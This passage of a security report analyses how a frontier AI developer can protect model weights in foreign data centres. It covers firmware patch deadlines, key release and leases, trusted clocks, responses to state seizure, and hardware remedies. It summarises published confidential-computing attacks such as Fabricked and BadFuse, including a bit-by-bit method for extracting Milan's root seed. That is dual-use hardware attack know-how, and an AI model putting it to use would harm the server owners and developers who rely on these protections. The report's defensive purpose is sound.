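AMD and the researchers who found StackWarp disagree about how serious it is. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that a hypervisor could corrupt the stack pointer, a register that programs use to keep track of their work, in a confidential virtual machine sharing its processor core. AMD rated the flaw low severity. The researchers told SecurityWeek that attackers could steal confidential keys and passwords, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack can run the host's code inside the virtual machine. A developer should go by the researchers' description, because host code running inside the virtual machine might be able to read the weight key. The Hacker News also lists Naples and Rome as affected and AMD does not, but neither chip supports SEV-SNP.

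*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) describes an attack on the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. When a server turns on SEV-SNP, the secure processor writes the table of page owners to main memory. The researchers changed the start-up firmware so that the network's routing stayed unlocked, then diverted these writes. The table remained as the hypervisor had prepared it, so the hypervisor could alter pages it should not have been able to touch.

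The attack achieves results similar to DDRop's on Intel servers, but doesn't require physical access to the machine. The team turned on debug mode in a running virtual machine after an average of 1.97 attempts, which took 1.59 milliseconds, and could then read its memory. They also succeeded every time they tried to give a modified image the launch measurement of an approved one. They tested only Turin, but AMD's bulletin also lists Milan and Genoa.

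In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) reached the same two results by tricking the secure processor into changing the network's settings. They think both attacks are signs of a systemic weakness in the design. AMD had fixes for Fabricked 16 to 19 weeks after the researchers reported it, and for BREAKFAST after 9 to 11 weeks. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* describes another flaw, disclosed by AMD in October 2025, in the set-up of the page table. More flaws of this kind seem likely.

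Neither paper reports forging the firmware version. A host that keeps old firmware to use Fabricked still has to sign with the old version's key, so the developer can refuse it. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the minimum version to require for each chip, and for Milan it also names a flag to check.

This list does not show that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues looked at Intel first but gave up because its checks are proprietary and undocumented, whereas AMD has published much of the relevant code. They cite a Google review that considered malicious start-up firmware on TDX and found no weakness, but the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code.

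### The months before publication

Researchers normally keep a flaw secret until a fix is available. Schlüter and colleagues point out that this is awkward for confidential computing, because the cloud provider may be the attacker but must learn of the flaw before its customers do in order to install the fix. The researchers told only AMD and left further disclosure to the company.

Server makers received the fixes for Fabricked in November and December 2025. The attack became public in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. For about four months, a capable host could have compared the old and new firmware to work out what AMD had changed. A developer that waited for the announcement would have kept accepting the old version during that time. It is safer to set the update deadline from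 the day the firmware comes out, whether or not AMD has explained what it fixes.

### Extracting the root seed from Milan

AMD's version-dependent keys work only if the root seed stays secret, since anyone who has it can calculate the signing key for every version. Shen and Qin extracted the seed from an EPYC 7413, a Milan processor, using only software. They needed administrator control of the machine and the ability to rewrite its flash chip, both of which the host already has.

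They first had to run their own code on the secure processor, a step they named MilanLaunchy. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in November 2021 with few details. The chip checked AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but did not check the decrypted result. By changing the decryption key, the researchers could change the decrypted program without altering the signed file. They could control only the program's first four bytes, which took about 2³² (four billion) guesses and a few minutes. Four bytes were enough for an instruction that passed control to their own code.

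AMD's protection still held at this point. AMD had responded to the flaw in 2021 by raising the bootloader's security version number. It could not fix the permanent start-up code in chips it had already sold, so a host can always reinstall the old bootloader and take control of it, but the chip then provides only the seed for that old version. Shen and Qin agree that this response was effective against MilanLaunchy alone.

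The second step, BadFuse, defeated it. The chip stops software from reading the root seed once start-up has finished, but the researchers found that they could still burn more of its fuses. They describe two ways to use this:

- **A new public key.** They could make the chip trust their own public key in place of AMD's. It would then accept firmware that they had signed themselves and marked as version 255, the highest possible, and give it a seed from which they could calculate all the others.
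- **One bit at a time.** They could burn one bit of the seed to 1, restart the server and see whether its signing key had changed. If it had, the bit had been 0. If not, it was already 1.

The bit-by-bit method takes 256 restarts, one for each bit. If each restart took ten minutes (an invented figure), the host would need about 43 hours. The method also overwrites the seed in the chip, so the server can no longer sign genuine reports with its original key, although the host could forge them.

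With the root seed, a host can sign a report for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released. It can reinstall the latest firmware afterwards. A report from a Milan chip therefore no longer proves that the server is up to date. A host with the seed can also use an ordinary computer to request the weight key, as it could with the Intel key from TEE.fail.

### AMD's answer

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls the first step a "legacy attack" and says that it does not work on firmware from MilanPI 1.0.0.3 onwards. The public record of the original flaw, CIRCL's *cve-2021-26315* (2021), lists the fix as arriving one version later. AMD's notice does not mention the extraction of the root seed. When Shen and Qin reported BadFuse, AMD replied that it did not believe any action was necessary, because an attacker would first need MilanLaunchy,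 which exploits a flaw AMD had already disclosed.

The age of the first flaw is little comfort because the host, which the developer doesn't trust, chooses the firmware and can return to the vulnerable version for long enough to extract the seed. Requiring newer firmware used to protect the developer because the old version could not sign as the new one, but BadFuse removes that protection.

Shen and Qin propose blocking changes to the seed's fuses, or turning on an existing error check that would detect such changes. These are mainly hardware design suggestions for AMD, and no announced update restores trust in Milan's reports. Shen and Qin have published their code, so attackers will not have to repeat all their work.

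The damage appears to be limited to older servers. Genoa and Turin check the firmware again after decrypting it, which prevents MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin tested BadFuse only on Milan, and AMD does not publicly document how it protects the seed, so the fuses of later chips may have the same weakness. To check, an attacker would need another way to run code on the secure processor.

A developer can refuse to send weights to Milan servers. AMD uses a different intermediate key to sign certificates for each processor family, so a host cannot use a Milan seed to impersonate a Turin processor. A frontier developer should lose little by excluding Milan, since servers with the latest GPUs can use newer processors.

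### A flaw, a patch and a deadline

Suppose a developer has 100 servers abroad. On day 0, researchers publish a flaw like Fabricked, when a fix is already available. The host patches every server on day 25, and the developer's policy rejects the old version from day 30.

| Period | Firmware on the servers | Versions the policy accepts | Who could exploit the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before day 0 | Old | Old and new | Anyone who already knew about it |
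| Day 0 to day 25 | Old | Old and new | The host, or an intruder in its systems |
| Day 25 to day 30 | New | Old and new | A host that rolls a server back |
| From day 30 | New | New only | Nobody who needs a new key release |

If the host is honest, the main danger is that an intruder uses the published attack, which is possible for 25 days. A dishonest host has 30 days in which it can roll one server back to older firmware, request the weight key and read it from memory. Every attestation in that period would pass. The developer could detect the rollback only by recording the version each server reports and checking whether any server has returned to an older one.

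The obvious alternative is to refuse the old version on day 0. At that moment none of the 100 servers has the fix, so any server that restarts cannot load the model. If 2% of the running servers restart each day for ordinary reasons, such as faults and power cuts, then by day 25

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 40%

of them would be offline. The other 60 would continue to run with the flaw, because they received the weight key before the policy changed. To end the exposure on day 0, the developer would have to shut those down as well and go without the whole site for 25 days.

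A developer could reduce the danger without stopping the service by recording the highest version each chip has reported and refusing any lower version from that chip. Unpatched servers could still restart, but a server patched on day 25 could not return to the old version and obtain a key on day 26. The developer could also ask the host to patch a few servers first and move the most valuable model to them. A contract can require the host to install fixes within a set period, such as a week, but the developer should still enforce the deadline through the key-release service.

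The right deadline depends on the model. Thirty days of exposure may be acceptable to keep customers if competitors have nearly matched the model. For the developer's strongest model, a temporary shutdown is probably better, because theft of the weights can't be undone. The developer should set each model's deadline before a flaw appears and keep enough capacity elsewhere to make a shutdown bearable.

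### Keys released before the fix

If the host copied the weight key from a vulnerable server on day 10, it can still decrypt the weight files on its disks after installing the fix on day 25. The developer could ask the host to delete those files, but could not check that it had.

The developer should still replace the weight key after a serious flaw. A host that copied only the old key could not use it to decrypt later models. If each server has its own weight key, the developer can also use its log to identify which keys went to vulnerable machines and look for unexplained restarts. A clean log does not mean the weights are safe, because attacks like Fabricked can read a running server's memory without requesting a key.

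Other secrets are easier to replace. If the virtual machine held passwords or the keys that identify it to users, the developer can cancel them and issue new ones, so the stolen copies stop working. The developer should do this after the fix is in place, because a server that is still vulnerable could leak the replacements too.

The developer must also consider whether the flaw could have exposed the chip's own secrets. If the host could have stolen only the signing key for an old firmware version, the developer can use the server again once the firmware is updated and the old version is refused. If the host could have stolen the root seed, as on Milan, the developer should permanently remove the chip from its approved list.

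## What can the developer still do if the host seizes the site?

A developer that loses control of a foreign data centre can refuse to release more keys to the servers there, and software it approved beforehand can erase the weights from machines that are still running. The developer cannot recover a copy that someone has already extracted. Running servers are harder to deal with because they no longer need the weight key, so a change in the release policy does not affect them until they restart.

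### What the state would hold

Suppose the host's government sends officials into the building, and they take control of the disks, the servers and the people who work there.

| What the state holds | If it cannot break the TEE | If it can |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights on disk | Unreadable files, which it can keep in case the key leaks later | The whole model, once it has the weight key |
| Running machines | Use of the model through its normal interface, until the software stops | The weight key or the weights themselves |
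| Powered-off machines | Expensive hardware with no readable weights in memory | Attestation keys, which help only while the developer still accepts those chips |
| Staff | Their passwords and their knowledge of the system | Help with attacking the machines |

Seized servers are most valuable while they are running, so a state that knows this will keep the power on. When a server loses power, its CPU loses the key to the confidential virtual machine's memory, and its GPUs lose the weights they were holding.

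The staff could be more useful to the host than all the machines if one of them can change the key release policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief who recruits such a person can decrypt the weights. A government can arrest that person. Therefore, nobody who works at the site, and preferably nobody who lives in the country, should be able to approve a key release.

### Locking out the seized servers

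| Measure | Who enforces it | If the host cuts the network | Effect on a server that has loaded the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new key releases | The developer's key-release service | Still works | None until it restarts |
| Revoke the chips' certificates, or remove the chips from the approved list | The chip maker, or the developer's verifier | Still works | None until it next has to attest |
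| Keep the key service offline except at loading | The developer | Still works | None |
| Order the server to shut down | The approved software on the server | Defeats it | Stops it if the order arrives |
| Let the server run only on a short lease | The approved software on the server | Triggers it | Stops it when the lease runs out |

The developer can remove every chip at the site from its approved list within minutes of learning about the seizure. It can also ask Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to revoke the chips' certificates. This will probably take longer, because the developer has to persuade the chip maker, but it helps other companies too. Their verifiers might otherwise accept an attestation signed with a key the state had extracted from a seized server.

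Keeping the key service offline helps even before the developer knows anything is wrong, because if the state sends a forged attestation in the first hour of a secret takeover, it won't receive a key.

The state controls the site's cables, so it can block a remote shutdown order. The signals that pay-TV companies sent to cancel a subscription had the same weakness. A lease avoids this because the software needs regular permission to keep running, so blocking a message has the same effect as a refusal. *T-Lease* (Trach, Faqeh and colleagues, 2021) defines a lease as permission to use a shared resource for a limited time, during which the holder does not have to check back with the owner.

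Leases need renewing every few minutes, so some service must always be online. The developer can keep the key that unlocks the weights on a separate service that is normally disconnected. The online service can only extend leases, so a thief who broke into it could keep seized servers running but could not decrypt anything.

### A 15-minute lease

Suppose the developer gives each server a lease of 15 minutes. A renewal works like this:

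1. The software inside the TEE notes the time and sends a fresh attestation to the renewal service.
2. The service checks the attestation against the current policy and returns a signed permission for 15 minutes.
3. The software counts the 15 minutes from the time it noted in step 1.
4. If no new permission arrives before the time is up, the software stops answering users, overwrites the weights in GPU memory, deletes its keys and shuts down.

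Step 3 stops the host from lengthening the lease by delaying the reply. Trach and colleagues give the general rule that the holder's lease must always fall within the period recorded by whoever granted it. Renewal also lets the developer apply a new policy to servers that are already running, for example after a serious firmware flaw is found.

A server renews its lease at 12:00. At 12:02 officials take over the building and cut its connection to the outside world. The software can go on running the model for

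15 − 2 = 13 minutes,

and erases the weights at 12:15. In Asad and Grunseid's main test, a protected server with eight GPUs produced about 2,500 tokens per second. At that speed, the state could get about 1.9 million tokens out of each server before the lease ended. That is a good deal of text, but it is a long way from having the model.

The outcome is worse if the officials leave the network connected and nobody alerts the developer. The attestations still pass, so the leases keep renewing. If the developer learns of the seizure at 12:40, a server that renewed at 12:39 will run until 12:54, which is 52 minutes after the takeover. The longest exposure is the time it takes to notice plus one full lease, so shortening the lease achieves little if the news takes a day to arrive. The developer needs a source of information that the host does not control, such as its own employees at the site.

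Thirteen minutes is also enough for an attack prepared in advance, since one like Fabricked takes only milliseconds. A lease therefore helps most against a state that seizes the servers before working out how to attack them.

### A clock that the host cannot alter

The 13 minutes depend on the software measuring time correctly. A virtual machine usually reads the time from the timestamp counter, which counts ticks inside the processor. *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests* (Dadhania, 2023) explains that the hypervisor normally controls two settings, a multiplier and an offset, that determine the value the virtual machine reads. A malicious hypervisor can use them to stop the virtual machine's clock.

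If the clock runs at a fraction *v* of its true speed, a lease with 13 minutes left lasts 13/*v* minutes of real time.

| Clock that the software uses | Real time until the weights are erased |
|---|---|
| Protected counter, running correctly | 13 minutes |
| TPM running 32.5% slow | About 19 minutes |
| Ordinary counter slowed to a tenth of its speed | 130 minutes |
| Ordinary counter, stopped | No limit |

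A TPM, a separate security chip with its own clock, is a poor substitute for a protected counter. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which an attacker could make a TPM's clock drift by up to 32.5%. Trach and colleagues note that the operating system carries the TPM's replies and can delay them. A signed reading of 12:10 therefore proves only that the time is 12:10 or later, possibly much later.

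Confidential virtual machines can have a better-protected clock. AMD's Secure TSC keeps the clock's multiplier and offset in encrypted memory that the hypervisor cannot change. The hypervisor still requests a clock speed when it creates the machine, but the processor reports the effective speed in a read-only register, which the software should use instead. Intel's TDX has a similar protection. According to a description of proposed Linux changes quoted in *KVM* (Tosatti, 2024), TDX makes the protected clock mandatory, while AMD's SEV-SNP makes it optional. A developer using AMD servers should therefore make Secure TSC a condition of the release policy. The launch measurement covers this setting because it is part of the virtual machine's initial state.

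Early TEEs such as SGX lacked a trusted clock, and researchers have tried to build one out of several machines. In TriHaRd, the servers in a cluster check their clocks against one another and against a time server elsewhere. The method works as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, which is a reasonable assumption about a hacker but not about a state that has seized the whole site.

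*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) mentions a simpler fallback, in which the software requests the time from a trusted outside source whenever it needs it. A seized server would get no reply once the state had cut the network. The software would have to treat a missing reply as expiry, so even a brief network fault would stop the model.

Another option is to limit the lease by computation instead of time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that let an AI chip perform a set amount of computation, after which it shuts down or slows down until the operator obtains a new licence. For the server in the example, 15 minutes at full speed would be about 2.2 million tokens. Slowing the clock would not give the state any more computation. But an idle server would never reach its limit, so it could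 hold readable weights indefinitely. A careful design would set both a time limit and a computation limit, and end the lease when either was reached.

### Frozen machines and stolen keys

The hypervisor decides when a virtual machine gets processor time, so it can keep the software from running even if the clock is perfect. Trach and colleagues describe an attack in which the operating system interrupts a program just after it checks its lease and resumes it after the lease expires. Their defence makes the check and the action that follows it succeed or fail together, but it is designed for short operations inside SGX.

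A state could use a cruder version of this attack. At 12:03 it pauses the virtual machine and never resumes it. The erasure due at 12:15 doesn't happen, and the weights stay in the GPUs' memory as long as the power is on. The state cannot use the model while the machine is paused, and if it resumes the machine, properly written software will detect that the lease has expired and erase everything. But the state can take weeks to bring in specialists and equipment. The lease therefore limits how long the state can run the model, but not how long it can hold the machine with the weights in memory.

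To close this gap, something the host cannot pause, such as the GPU's own firmware, has to do the erasing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes a firmware update that would disable AI chips without a valid licence. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they have certain common security features, which NVIDIA's H100 appears to have. The proposal aims to prevent unregulated training, but the same mechanism could perhaps wipe a GPU's memory when a lease expires. NVIDIA would have to build it, and the timer would have to keep running while the virtual machine was paused.

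None of these measures works once the state has the weight key, because it can then run the model on software that does not require a lease. Revoking a certificate adds it to a list that verifiers check before granting access. A thief with a readable copy of the model does not need that access, so revocation can limit future access but has no effect on copies already taken.

If the weight key has not leaked, the developer can still make the encrypted files harder to open later by destroying the wrapping key that protects the seized site's weight keys. It can do this if it used a separate wrapping key for each site. Someone who later broke into the key service could not then get a key that opens the seized files. Destroying the wrapping key does not cost the developer the model, because it has the original at home. The state could still extract the weight key from a running machine, or wait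 for someone to break the cipher.

### Destroyed or captured?

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel has already damaged data centres in the Gulf. Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE and Bahrain on 1 March 2026, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). They hit two buildings in the UAE directly, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are designed to stop intruders, not missiles.

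Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that AWS gave up in September on recovering data stored only in its Bahrain region, or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some with the help of backups.

Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, the site where OpenAI plans to run its models. On 3 April, its Revolutionary Guards published a video threatening to destroy the site if the United States bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, according to eWeek's *Iran Threatens ‘Annihilation’ of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for space there, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's report, published by Hindustan Times as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, puts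 the cost of an AI data centre at $50 billion or more per gigawatt.

These attacks and threats involve destruction, and none of the reports describes anyone capturing a server. A missile that destroys a rack of GPUs costs a great deal of money, but it also destroys the copy of the weights inside, and the developer has other copies. If a server is captured, the hardware may be undamaged and whoever captured it may also have the model.

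The Journal reports that Emirati officials have raised the idea of building data centres underground and placing drone defences nearby. These precautions might protect a site from an Iranian attack, but they would not make it harder for the UAE's own government to seize it.

A developer far from the site may not be able to tell whether its servers were destroyed or captured, because either way they stop responding. AWS said in September that it could not restore access to the data, but that does not mean every disk was destroyed. After a strike, firefighters, repair crews and scrap dealers may get close to the racks, perhaps with the cameras off and the guards gone. The developer should treat any server that stops responding in a war as captured. It should remove the server's chips from the approved list, destroy the site's wrapping key if the whole site is lost, and readmit a surviving machine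 only after its own staff have inspected it.

### Who can switch the service off?

With a short lease, an ordinary network fault can shut down the site's servers. If servers renew a 15-minute lease every five minutes, they have between ten and 15 minutes left when a cable breaks. A longer fault stops every server at the site, and each one then has to attest again and reload the model. In wartime, an enemy could cut the cables to shut down servers that drones had not hit. Someone outside the Gulf might do the same by overwhelming the renewal service with traffic.

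The consequences of a false alarm grow as governments come to rely on these models. In November 2026, OpenAI's regional policy lead told WAM, the Emirati state news agency, about four recent agreements with Abu Dhabi entities covering government, energy, investment and technology applications (*UAE sets global model in harnessing AI for societal progress*, 2026). The article does not specify where the models will run. If they ran on leased servers in Abu Dhabi, a false alarm could stop work in ministries and energy companies at the same time.

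A longer lease reduces this risk but gives a state that seizes the site more time to use the model. With a week-long lease, renewed daily, the service would survive six days without contact, but a state that cut the network could use the model for up to seven days. The March strikes disrupted banking and payment services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours, according to Small Wars Journal, so a one-day lease might be too short for a service that has to work through a war. The developer could also put a second renewal service in another country, on separate cables. That would help with accidents and attacks on a single centre, but not if the site lost every connection.

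The host will probably worry more that the developer will deliberately refuse to renew the lease, either in a commercial dispute or because the developer's government orders it to. A state that wanted "sovereign" AI might reasonably object to a service that a foreign company can end in 15 minutes, and ask for a guarantee of continuity. The developer cannot give an unconditional guarantee without giving up the lease, but it can agree in advance on the grounds for refusing a renewal and reserve capacity in another country to take over. Data residency rules may restrict the use of that capacity, though the UAE relaxed its own rules after the strikes and let some organisations move data abroad.

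The host can also stop the service. NVIDIA notes that the platform operator can cut the power, block the network or refuse to start the virtual machine. Both sides would usually lose if either stopped the service. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that funds in the region were discussing a share in an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. A government whose funds owned part of OpenAI would have another reason not to seize the company's servers.

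The most workable arrangement may be to set a different lease length for each model. A ministry could run on an older model, whose theft would matter less, with a lease of several days. The developer's strongest model would have a 15-minute lease, and customers would have to accept that it sometimes stops without warning.

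## What would make the protection stronger against a host that owns the building?

Leases and key refusals do not protect weights the host has already copied. Researchers and security specialists have proposed about a dozen ways to make the theft itself harder. The table shows the least powerful host that could get around each one if the developer relied on it alone.

| Remedy | What it stops | Least powerful host that defeats it | Main cost | Available now? |
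|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main-memory encryption with integrity and freshness | Listening to or altering memory traffic | One that opens servers and attacks the processor itself | Slower memory, new processors | Not on servers |
| GPU memory encryption | Reading the memory stacks in the GPU package | One that attacks the CPU instead | Perhaps a tenth of the GPU's power | Unconfirmed |
| GPU attestation bound to its CPU | Borrowing a report from a GPU elsewhere | One with a stolen CPU key and a real GPU | Changes to chips and software | Partly |
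| Decryption only inside the GPU | Attacks through the CPU | One that breaks into the GPU | New chips | Research designs |
| Tamper-responding enclosures | Opening a server unnoticed | One with a state laboratory | Cooling and repairs | For small devices |
| Approved-chip lists and location proofs | A stranger with a stolen key | One that opens its own listed servers | Little | Yes, in part |
| Developer's or third-country staff | Secret physical access | A state that seizes the site | Round-the-clock shifts | Yes |
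| Cameras and seals | Access that leaves no record | One that needs only a few minutes | Little | Yes |
| Random inspection | Devices left in many servers | One that opens a single server briefly | Servers out of service | Yes |
| Splitting the weights | Theft of the whole model from one site | One that can rebuild the missing part | Long delays | Not for frontier models |
| Scrambled memory layout | Easy use of a raw memory copy | One that controls the hypervisor | Slower loading | Prototype |
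| Limits on outbound traffic | Bulk theft over the network | One that copies data inside the building | Little | Yes |
| Hosting only weaker models | Loss of the best model | None, but the host can still steal the weaker one | A worse service | Yes |

### Stronger memory encryption

TEE.fail exploited repeated ciphertext, and DDRop exploited the lack of freshness protection. A processor that kept a protected counter for every block of memory, as early SGX did, would stop both attacks. The host would then have to attack the processor itself, for instance with voltage glitches.

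Chuang and colleagues write that combining this protection with the large memory of a server will take further research. An AI server may need counters for only part of its memory, though. The most valuable contents of its main memory are keys and the tables that control access, and these are small. A table with one eight-byte entry for each two-megabyte page in a terabyte of memory takes up about four megabytes. Early SGX protected at least 128 megabytes with counters, so a chip maker could perhaps bring them back for a small region of memory.

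Programmers can imitate part of this on existing servers. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports researchers' suggestion to store a 64-bit counter beside every 64 bits of data, so that the ciphertext stops repeating. This doubles the space the data needs, which is acceptable for a key. A developer could add these counters in its own image, but only Intel can rewrite the program that certifies attestation keys. The method also fails against DDRop, because old data comes with a valid old counter.

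### Weights that only the GPU can decrypt

Jain and colleagues called the overhead of encrypting GPU memory prohibitive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives a rough estimate for the H100. The GPU moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, authenticated encryption takes about 75 operations per byte, and the chip can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. Encryption would therefore use

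(3 × 10¹² × 75) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11%

of its capacity, and a dedicated circuit might do better. A developer worried about theft could well accept that. But GPU memory encryption only matters if the host gets inside the package, and a host that forges a CPU attestation doesn't need to.

TEE.fail showed that an attacker can pass off a distant GPU's attestation as their own. A GPU could prevent this by signing a hash of the key it shares with its virtual machine, which would show the verifier which machine the GPU serves. The device checks in TDISP are a step in this direction. Yet a host with a stolen CPU key could plug a genuine GPU into an unprotected computer, and the GPU would correctly attest to that connection.

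A better remedy is to stop relying on the CPU. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for AI chips that receive encrypted data and decrypt it only after blocking the host from their memory. The key-release service could then encrypt the weight key for a specific GPU, so a host that had compromised the CPU would get only ciphertext. Blackwell still relies on the CPU's TEE for memory isolation and code checks, but Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the CPU from the trusted computing base.

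Such a GPU would also have to restrict which commands it accepts, because a hostile CPU could extract the weights by combining permitted operations, such as copying memory and sending out results. Ascend-CC has the chip's firmware attest to the order of tasks. The alternative in the SL5 standard is to run only programs verified not to leak data, alone or in combination. New security features take years to reach a chip, so developers would have to press for them while the chip maker is still designing it.

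### Enclosures that erase their secrets

The IBM 4758 could detect an intrusion and erase its keys, but it was a single card. FlexHEG is a proposal to do the same for AI chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which a sealed enclosure holds one or more AI chips, their memory and a small "guarantee processor" that can enforce rules on how the chips are used. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key that signs attestations. It can also permanently disable the AI chip. Nobody can trigger this remotely, which might reassure a host that feared a foreign company could destroy its hardware.

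An enclosure could detect an intrusion with a battery-powered mesh like the 4758's. *Technical Options* also describes deriving the secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so that drilling through the wall destroys the key. This method needs no battery but may take seconds to react. Radio waves inside the enclosure can also reveal a foreign object. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) warns that a determined attacker might build a replica to study how the sensor responds. A host with hundreds of identical servers could study one of those instead.

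Cooling is a harder problem for an AI server than for a bank's security card. A B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat through the wall without leaving a gap for a probe. Two suggestions are to pass the air through metallised foam or to exchange heat between two separate liquid loops at the wall.

Repairs are also difficult, because technicians should not be able to open the enclosure. If each GPU had a 5% chance of failing in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one failure in a sealed rack of 72 would be

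1 − 0.95⁷² ≈ 97.5%.

The owner would have to install spare GPUs from the start and leave any that fail in place. Smaller enclosures are easier to replace, but engineers have to fit them closely to each type of chip.

In 2025 IBM and Private Machines sold four devices with the top FIPS rating, none of them an AI server. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware, according to a job advertisement jonathan h posted on LessWrong. *Technical Options* judges that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though it could not estimate the cost per device. An enclosure would still force a host to do much more than plug in a $159 board.

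### Approved machines at an approved address

After WireTap and TEE.fail, blockchain networks that use TEEs stopped treating a valid attestation as sufficient. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that every network that published a response either already controlled which operators could join or began to.

A developer can list the processors it accepts and also check who holds them. Google now publishes a registry of the Intel machines that run its confidential virtual machines. Flashbots, which develops blockchain software, has added this check to its verification tools, where it takes a single web request. Intel has designed a more general method, Platform Ownership Endorsement, which lets any operator sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor changes its identity and cancels the old statement, which helps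 after a key theft. The tools for this method had not shipped when the post appeared in 2026, and AMD had announced no equivalent.

Proof of Cloud is an alliance that keeps a register of which machines are in which data centres, so that users need not take an operator's word for it. zkVerify (2025), a member, writes that several members check and sign each entry, using audits and visits. The alliance plans three levels of assurance:

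- **Level 1:** people confirm that a provider controls a particular machine.
- **Level 2:** the machine also provides evidence from its TPM.
- **Level 3:** monitoring continues after the first check.

Only Level 1 was running in 2026. zkVerify describes the register as open to anyone, but the later post reports finding no public way to search it.

Level 2 draws on a research paper with the same name, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposes a protocol to link the processor's attestation to the data centre's own hardware. Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* explains that the protocol relies on two roots of trust, the chip maker and the data centre operator. A developer that distrusts its host would therefore still have to rely on that host.

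Suppose a stranger extracts a key from a second-hand server, and a host extracts one from a server in its own racks. Both send the developer forged attestations.

| Check | Stranger | Host |
|---|---|---|
| Is the processor on the developer's list? | No | Yes |
| Does the register place it in the approved building? | No | Yes |
| Does the operator confirm that it controls the processor? | No | Yes, because the host is the operator |
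| Have witnesses seen the machine there? | No | Yes, before the host attacked it |

Even a perfectly accurate proof of the server's location would not protect against the host, because the host can attach an interposer at the approved address. Flashbots says users have to trust the hosting provider.

Even an honest provider may not be free to refuse a government's demand. According to the 2026 post, the American government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, ordering recipients to hand over records without telling the customer. Other governments may have similar powers.

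Lists are still useful because they narrow the possible attackers from anyone with a second-hand server to the few parties that can reach the listed machines. Proof of Cloud's third level would be the most useful against a foreign host, provided someone other than the host did the monitoring.

### People, cameras and inspections

The SL5 standard requires two people with its highest clearance to be present in the secure area at all times. One of them has to escort anyone without that clearance, including suppliers' technicians. A week has 168 hours, so with 40-hour weeks this takes

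2 × 168 ÷ 40 = 8.4,

or at least nine people for each secure area, before holidays and illness. That is a small expense next to a building full of GPUs. If these people work for the developer, or come from a third country that both sides trust, the host's technicians will find it hard to attach a device unseen.

The host government could still threaten or arrest the staff. The task force that wrote the standard is unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough to stop the most capable states. If the government seizes the site, the staff cannot stop it, but they may be able to warn the developer to stop renewing the leases.

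Cameras and tamper-evident seals cost less, and inspectors already use both to monitor nuclear material. A seal reveals a break-in only when somebody checks it, by which time the weights may be gone. *Technical Options* notes that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but argues that it would be hard to defeat those on a large share of a data centre's chips without detection. This is reassuring for a treaty on AI training, where cheating would require many chips, but a thief who wants the weights needs only the few servers that hold one copy.

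Cameras are more useful if the developer itself watches the feed and treats any interruption as an intrusion. The response also has to be fast, because an attacker can install DDRop's board in a few minutes. The US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, on which the SL5 standard draws, allow guards 5 minutes to answer an alarm if the material is in the open and 15 if it is locked away.

The developer could also remove servers at random and inspect them with X-rays and electrical tests. Inspecting five out of 100 servers gives a 5% chance of finding a device the host has installed in only one of them, and a 42% chance of finding at least one if the host has installed devices in ten. Repeating the inspection every month for a year would raise the chance of finding a single device to about 46%, if the host left it in place. A sensible host would remove the device as soon as it had the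 key, so inspections are better at exposing widespread tampering than at catching one quick theft.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests counting chips by their unique identifiers and jointly monitoring everything that enters or leaves a data centre. It estimates that the chip counts could be ready within a year and the monitoring within two. These measures would make it difficult for a host to take a GPU to an outside laboratory, but would not stop the host from attacking a server in its rack.

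### Splitting or scrambling the weights

A developer could split a model between sites so that no single host has all of it. If one site held the first half of the layers and another, 5,000 kilometres away, held the rest, every new token would require a round trip between them. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each round trip would take at least 50 milliseconds, adding at least 25 seconds to a 500-token answer. A host that stole its half could not run the model, though it might be able to train a replacement for the missing layers by observing the results that came back.

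Secret sharing would hide the weights better. The developer fills a table *R* with random numbers, gives *R* to one site and *W* − *R* to the other. With suitable arithmetic, neither table alone reveals anything about *W*, but

*Rx* + (*W* − *R*)*x* = *Wx*.

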